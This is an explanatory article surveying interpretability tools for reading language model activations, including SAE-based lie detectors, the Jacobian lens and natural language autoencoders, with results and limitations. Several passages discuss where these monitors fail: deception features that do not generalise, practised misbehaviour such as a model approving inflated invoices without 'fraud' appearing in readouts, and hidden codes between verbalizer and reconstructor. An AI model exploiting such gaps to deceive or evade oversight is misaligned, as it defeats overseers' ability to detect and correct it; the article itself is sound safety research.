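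A search that ignores labels does find features that change when a model gives false answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. They told the models to be honest, gave them a neutral instruction, or told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 10%.

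Long and colleagues then compared each SAE feature's average value under the three instructions, measured just before the answer. The honest and neutral averages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive average diverged from both, most sharply between layers 10 and 16. One feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 was strongly active under the deceptive instruction but not under the honest one.

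The dictionary contains features that track something about instructed lying, but it is less clear what. The deceptive instruction contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and a feature could respond to those words whether or not the model goes on to lie. Gemma 2 9B, the second model in the study, still got 44% of negated statements right when told to lie, so comparing its true and false answers under that instruction would have separated lying from being told to lie. The published averages mix the two kinds of answer. Long and colleagues also didn't steer or ablate the features, so their study doesn't establish whether the features cause the false answers.

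Features with labels about deception also carry some information when one combines enough of them: Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a classifier on 1,598 such features and got an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a classifier on raw activations. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

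A harder test is to train a lie detector on one kind of lie and try it on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) did this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* with layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using either the raw activations or all 131,072 features of an SAE. They trained the detectors on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset from Cundy and Gleave in which responses contradict facts given earlier in the conversation. They then tested the detectors on four other kinds of lie. The last column gives an approximate ceiling from new probes, each trained and tested on the same kind of lie. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the response was deceptive.

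| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling (raw / SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

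*AUROC of the logistic probes of Moustafa and colleagues.*

The SAE features only match the raw activations. In the middle columns this match is not very informative, because both detectors are close to chance on two kinds of lie and worse than chance on the fourth. The ceilings are more informative because they hardly differ, so the SAE seems to preserve most of the information that distinguishes a lie from an honest response of the same type. However, a probe could be using cues specific to each dataset, and Moustafa and colleagues tested only one layer and did no significance tests.

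The fourth row suggests that there may be no general deception feature. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In a second model, Mistral Small 3.1, the same type of probe fell to 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues think that a plain fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge may point in opposite directions along whatever the probe has learned, although they also blame the low scores on the large difference between the training and test data. If models represent different kinds of lies differently, a feature could correctly detect one kind and still be inactive in the Secret Agenda game.

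### SAE features against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a classifier built from a few SAE features generalised worse than a probe on raw activations at detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had expected the opposite, because if the SAE's dictionary separated the model's concepts cleanly, a classifier using only a few of its features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Like deception, harmful intent depends on what someone is trying to do, and the wording can be misleading.

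The probes were trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like a count of its words. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks absent from the training data.

A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about twenty features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

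One cause was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activation, its score was lower by only 0.002 on new examples from the training distribution, but by 0.048 on the final test. The loss is small, but it occurs mainly on requests unlike the training data, where a safety monitor would need to work.

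Smith and colleagues are unsure about the rest. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They also mention that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. Adding SAE probes did not improve test scores on average, even with very few training examples, very unequal classes or wrong training labels. SAE probes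 also tended to do worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data.

For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase.

Weak baselines can make SAE probes look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token of a text and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

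They also found a feature that searching the labels for Italy would miss. It recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They found it by comparing feature values on labelled examples. DeLeeuw and colleagues could have done the same with honest and dishonest speeches.

The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, since a probe, unlike an SAE, needs labelled examples of its target. A dashboard can therefore reveal something nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes as well.

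Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw using an ordinary probe. They ran it over text from the Pile and read the tokens on which it scored highest, in effect making a dashboard for the probe. Doing the same for lying would still require known lies to train the probe on, and the results of Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the wrong kind of lies would be of little use.

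## How much of a model's processing can be read as single words?

A token readout turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary and, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. A dashboard's panel of logit effects is a token readout for a single feature. Researchers can also apply a token readout to a whole activation to get a rough idea of what the model is processing at that layer and token.

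### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest such readout is the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer. If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, then

scores = W_U · norm(hₗ)

These are the scores the model would give to each possible next token if the remaining layers added nothing.

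*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. In earlier layers it shows words like "been" and "not".

The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because they may represent a concept differently from the last layer. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the last layer uses the first for "table" and the second for "spider". If a middle layer uses the first number for "spider", the activation (2, 0) there stands for "spider". But the logit lens gives "table" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0 (leaving out the rescaling).

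The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Its readouts predict the next token well but tend to skip the steps in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a prompt where the model had to get to "red" by way of Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onward, while "Mars" appeared only further down the list, where a user could easily miss it.

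### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The derivation starts with a small change δ to the activation at layer l and token position t. This change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at later positions. For one such position, t′, the effect is approximately

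change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t) · δ

The term in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. Because the layers are not linear, the approximation holds only for small changes.

The researchers computed Jacobians on a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, from text like that used in pretraining, and averaged them:

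Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over passages, t and t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix for each layer, and the readout is

scores = W_U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged. In the example with two numbers, suppose the later layers usually move the first number into the second position. Then Jₗ turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so "spider" correctly scores 2 and "table" scores 0.

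Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally stands for from what it does on one prompt. Suppose strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 on each of ten prompts, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 only on the one prompt that asks about legs. The Jacobian for that prompt alone puts "eight" first. Over all ten prompts, the average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the J-lens puts "spider" first.

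On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and was the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses more broadly, on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens found these steps most reliably on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is not its purpose.

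### About 25 words at a time

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of these directions could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few directions with positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations that these sums can produce. An activation's J-space component is the closest point in that set.

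The researchers chose how many directions to allow by adding them until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically gave about 25 directions. Together, these never explained over 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did.

Even in a vector that stands for a single concept, the J-space component typically made up only 6–7% of the variance. To get this vector, the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

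*J-Space* points out that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information, so these figures do not mean that nine-tenths of the model's information is unreadable. The 25 words also do not represent 25 separate ideas, since several can relate to the same one. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

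In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers invited by Anthropic disagree about whether the count is too high or too low. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache think redundant tokens inflate it. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, think it could be too low because the J-lens misses concepts that have no token of their own.

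### What the small part does

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts at every token and left everything else alone. Claude then answered "6". (Swapping a planned rhyme similarly changed the words leading up to it.)

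One objection is that the "spider" direction may already contain a little of "8". To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Their main test identifies the concept without the J-lens. For each of 90 two-step questions, they took other prompts that used different clues to imply the same intermediate concept, such as China. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder, and swapped each separately.

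| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| The J-space components | 61% |
| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the intermediate's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

*Swaps on 90 two-step questions, from Gurnee and colleagues.*

The remainder of the vector changed some answers, mainly because later layers converted it back into J-space content. When the researchers blocked that conversion, the effect nearly disappeared. The J-space part is therefore small but accounts for most of the vector's effect on the answers to these questions.

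Butlin and co-authors have a reservation about a related result, that J-lens directions have an unusually wide influence on the rest of the model. The J-lens is designed to find directions that affect the output, so the ones it finds should tend to be influential anyway. This could explain why the "spider" direction makes Claude more likely to say "spider", but it seems less able to explain why swapping "spider" for "ant" makes Claude say "6".

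The J-space also matters more for some subjects than for others. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and so on, 42 of 48 swaps produced the right answer for the new country. Similar swaps between numbers never worked. Across all categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Claude may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

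When a model works out a sum, the word lists show the results of each step but little of the arithmetic that produced them. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the readout in that order at successively higher layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changes the answer to 70, as it should. But swapping 4 or 17 for another number has almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The researchers also drew an attribution graph for this sum, with J-lens directions as its nodes. In such graphs, most of the influence on the answer passes through the remainder, which has no words attached.

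### Facts the model uses without naming them

The model can also use a fact without relying on the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving eight passages, each in a language that the text did not name. In one case, with a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions while Claude read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
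|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

*One of the eight passages tested by Gurnee and colleagues.*

The other passages gave much the same result. "Spanish" was in the readout during all four tasks, so finding a word there does not prove that the model is using it for the current task. It is less clear where Claude got the language when it continued the passage. The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude could still have used attention to get the language from the passage itself. But it could have done the same when asked to name the language, and it answered "French".

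In the line-length experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to keep track of the number of characters in a line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the earlier study. The researchers gave it eleven passages with a fixed line width. When it continued one of them, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on word lists. When they asked how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty token positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although its answer contained none.

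Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S", but did not move the line break. The line break result is not very informative, since the readout had no numbers to swap in that case. Their absence matters more, because Claude needed some form of the count to break the line correctly and the readout did not show it.

The J-lens can also miss grammatical information that the model represents. The researchers built a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. On past-tense sentences, the probe's value rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Conversely, when they told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the readout, but a probe for the code's actual language hardly moved. A word may therefore be in the list because someone told the model to think about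 it, not because the model detected anything.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, on judging the sentiment of a text and on finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the most severe version of the test, and it did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries and translation. Its accuracy on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

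### What practised behaviour could hide

The researchers conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but can perform many practised tasks without it. This is a problem for safety if bad behaviour can become practised too. Suppose a company trains a model to process invoices, and the training accidentally rewards it thousands of times for approving one supplier's inflated bills. The model might learn to approve them without a word like "fraud" appearing in the readout, just as no number appears there when it breaks lines.

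Gurnee and colleagues accept this possibility. They do not claim that all strategic thinking passes through the J-space, and they do not think that monitoring it would be enough to show that a model is safe.

The J-lens would plausibly catch many schemes anyway. Models practise line breaks on an enormous amount of text, but few would get that much practice at an elaborate deception. Planning for an unfamiliar situation is more like answering the two-step questions, which did depend on the J-space. The readouts of two models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave also contained suspicious words.

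Nobody can yet predict which computations will use the J-space. The researchers partly define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space, so calling a task automatic explains little. Most people would not describe a multiple-choice exam as automatic, yet Claude could do one with much of its J-space removed. An investigator who sees "fraud" in a readout has a good reason to look further, but learns much less from its absence.

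### The features that have no words

To find out what lies outside the J-space, the researchers applied the J-lens to the direction of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature and measured whether the resulting scores were concentrated on a few tokens or spread over the vocabulary. Concentrated scores suggest that the feature represents something with a short name. Some features with concentrated scores only push the model to say a particular token next. Excluding those, at most about 15% of the features in any layer were in the J-space.

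One feature clearly in the J-space represented numeric constraints. Its top J-lens words included "limit" and "limits", and it activated on phrases such as "strictly positive". The features outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. They included one for the variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers.

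This is mildly reassuring, since most of what the word lists miss appears to be dull. But the inventory comes from an SAE, which has gaps of its own, so a computation with neither a word nor a feature will be missing from both lists. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that one SAE feature may combine content from inside and outside the J-space.

The J-lens can also correct mistakes on dashboards. One feature's top J-lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages that activated it included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. A labelling model might well call this feature "technical exposition", because its top examples were scientific passages about neutron capture, the Hubble constant and a conference on graph algorithms. Suppressing the feature also made Claude less likely to remark that a test scenario was artificial. Unlike the usual panel of logit effects, the J-lens includes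 the average effect of the layers between a feature and the output, so replacing the panel with a J-lens readout would improve dashboards with little extra work.

### Do the results hold in other models?

The paper's experiments use Anthropic's Claude models, but the researchers released code that works on open ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model and wrote one of the invited responses in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. Nanda found the evidence for readable intermediate steps convincing and thinks the J-lens is about as useful as SAEs. Nanda considers it good for suggesting what a model might be doing but less good for confirming it, because it will miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

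*JLence*, a small independent reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, supports some of the results but not the split between automatic and flexible processing. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" became the top word in the J-lens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, six layers earlier than in the logit lens. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

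But when the same project swapped Spanish for French, the model named the wrong language and continued the passage in French. Removing J-space directions from Gemma 2 9B was also no more selective than removing random ones. It lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for random directions.

These failures do not refute the findings on Claude. The models tested are much smaller, and the Gemma test removed a fixed set of 40 directions instead of those active at each token. The edits were also imprecise. Swapping France for China also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany. The split may exist only in larger models, as *JLence* suggests, or better edits might reveal it in small ones. The Spanish and line-length experiments used only eight and eleven passages, so they are worth repeating on a large open model.

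### Early layers and the choice of text

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the J-lens may fail to read what is there. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that the model itself changes at this depth. They mixed the input vectors of two countries and placed the mixture after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as they adjusted the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the jump is not an artifact of the J-lens. But early layers could still contain content that the J-lens cannot read.

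Averaging also means the J-lens may miss a direction that affects the output only in rare situations, because the direction's average effect will be small. As with SAE dictionaries, this is a particular concern for detecting deception by the model.

The text used for the average can also change the words in the readout. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text for Ministral-3-8B, an open model, and applied both to the same activations. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words on every prompt. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top words on at most 10% of prompts at that layer.

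Much of the meaning seems to survive this change. When He and colleagues broke the scores down into features that different words share, both top words had the same main feature on up to 78% of prompts. But a readout full of English words is weak evidence that a model thinks in English. Gurnee and colleagues saw English words in the readout when Claude answered a question in Chinese. Their stronger evidence is that swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed Claude's Chinese answer in the same way.

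### Ideas longer than one word

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and "blackmail" only as "black". Its list of words also doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Fake" might mean that Claude has recognised an email as fake or that it is about to write a fake one, and the paper has examples of both.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages leading up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages, then adjusted the average to isolate what distinguished that word from the others. On 126 multi-step questions, the template lens did about equally well whether the intermediate concept was one token long or several, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer concepts.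 But someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

They also trained a model to write short phrases whose directions together rebuild as much of an activation as possible. This requires far more computation than the J-lens, which lists single words, but phrases can describe things that single words cannot. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read a Python function that mistakenly removed entries from a dictionary while looping over it, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating".

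## Can a model be trained to describe activations in sentences?

A feature dictionary and a vocabulary are both fixed lists, so a readout that uses either has to describe every activation with the same entries. A language model could instead write a new description for each activation. For the invoice with the wrong total, it might write "the items don't add up to the total, but the user wants a quick approval", which no single word or feature label is likely to express.

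### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The earliest methods needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into the prompt of an ordinary language model, where a word would normally go, and ask the model to describe it. This works badly, presumably because models are trained to process word vectors at that point, not vectors from their own middle layers. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by asking one question about the gist of each short text and one about a detail. Each method received only the activation at the text's last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE scored 0.12.

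LatentQA, which scored 0.48, trains a second model to read the target model's activations and answer questions about them. Researchers record the activations from a conversation that starts with an instruction on how the target model should behave, for example that it should talk about quantum mechanics. Because they know the instruction, they know the right answers and can train the second model to give them.

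Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more kinds of training data. Their models, which they call activation oracles, also learn to answer classification questions and to predict the text around an activation, a task that needs no labels. In one demonstration, the target model played a version of Taboo in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word from the target's activations.

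*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), from the research lab Transluce, trains on ordinary web text. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a few active concepts from a learned set, and a decoder predicts the upcoming text from those concepts. Researchers can then train the decoder to answer questions, and because its information comes through the concepts, they can check which ones were active. But the set of concepts is fixed, so it could have gaps like those in an SAE's dictionary.

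### The round trip from activation to text and back

Asking questions about an activation is a problem when nobody knows what to ask, and a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

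A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target model:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short pieces of text about it.
- The reconstructor reads this text and outputs a vector. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

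If h is the activation, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the reconstructor's output, training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the FVE is 0.7.

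Plain copies of the target model produce nonsense at first, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. One text, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, stops mid-title at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the chronicle's formal style and the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

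Claude's summaries then drop out, and reinforcement learning takes over. Suppose the activation at "Jos" is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions (the descriptions and numbers are invented):

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean court history, with a title cut off at "Jos" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| A recipe, with a list of ingredients about to start | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |

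The average reward is −0.44. The first description's reward is 0.36 above that and the second's is 0.36 below, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. In the same step, training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring both of its outputs closer to (0.6, 0.8). A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Without a warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

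The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. That is high for a few lines of English, but FVE measures distance between vectors and doesn't show how much of the text is true.

### What the descriptions recover

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the three NLAs in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, and checked whether someone with only the description could recover that content. Scores improved during training for all three models in all five settings, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of classification questions. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, but the target models differ too much for a fair comparison.

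These tests show that training makes descriptions more informative, but a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them, so they don't establish that an investigator needs an NLA.

The best evidence for the method comes from a bug that Anthropic was already trying to explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to users who had written only in English. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Across five such conversations, each in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned others. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts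 into English but not the replies.

An investigator using feature dashboards might have found the same thing, but only with a suitable feature and a reason to look at it. An NLA has no dictionary, so a missing feature can't cause it to omit a concept. The investigator also doesn't have to search through hundreds of active features for the relevant one. An NLA may also describe information that is not stored along a single direction.

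Omissions and search failures can still occur in other forms. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and training does little to make the verbalizer mention a fact that hardly affects the reconstruction. Each standard NLA also covers only one layer and generates about 500 tokens per activation. Describing all 6,000 tokens between the two messages about the database would take 3 million tokens of output, so someone has to choose which of the 6,000 to examine.

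A verbalizer can produce a different false description for every activation. This makes its errors harder to correct than a bad feature label, which a researcher can correct once because it is wrong in the same way every time.

### Invented details

An NLA's description of the opening of a rhyme about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives this example and warns that descriptions can be wrong about both the text and the model's reasoning.

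To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 descriptions and compare them with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the results: 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

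Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim was true. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both signs are weak for any single claim. They were also found using claims about the text, and may not work for claims about the model's internal state. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

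*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model given only the description had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten options. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

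| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

*Accuracy and rate of invention in the released NLAs, from Lek and colleagues.*

The last column probably overstates the problem. A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so a correct description of what the model predicts will come next could count against the NLA. But many errors are inventions. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly included a real name but gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which share only some of its letters.

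It is unclear whether training increases the rate of invented content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the rate to fall, but it stayed roughly constant for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved, but so did the amount of useful information. They measured useful information by comparing the descriptions of very similar texts that had different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Such pairs became easier to tell apart from their descriptions, so the descriptions' accuracy doesn't come only from recognising the topic.

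### Why a false description can pass the test

Reconstruction training doesn't require any particular claim to be true. In the toy example, the verbalizer could add the correct date, 1519, or the wrong date, 1591. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) in both cases, the reward is the same.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checked how common this is by changing 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic the activation was known to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist.

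Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with a warm start on false summaries. They told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but wrong in every statement. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. Only 0.7% of the claims from the NLA trained on false summaries were plausible. For the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

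One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the part of each summary about the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims could also carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way the reconstructor can learn. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn what that phrase indicated.

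Training did remove useless material. In another run, Zhang and Turner added to every summary a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, because it was the same for every activation and took up space.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor can develop a private code, in which words are used consistently but misleadingly. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the exact wording of their NLAs' descriptions doesn't seem to carry much hidden information. But a code might survive rewording if it lies in which facts the description includes. In small artificial worlds where the truth is always known, Dingeto found codes in all five standard training runs. These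 codes were false statements that the original reconstructor relied on but an independently trained one mostly could not use.

### Is the verbalizer just guessing from the text?

An activation holds a lot of information about the preceding text. A verbalizer could recover the gist of that text and then write what a model would plausibly think on reading it. The warm start makes this more likely, since Claude's summaries are guesses based on the text. The resulting description might sound like a report of the model's thoughts but contain only what an investigator could have guessed from the transcript.

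Older tests often can't rule out that a description reflects only the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model that reads the original text does as well on some of these tests without any activations. For the same reason, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can pass a test by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the reconstruction.

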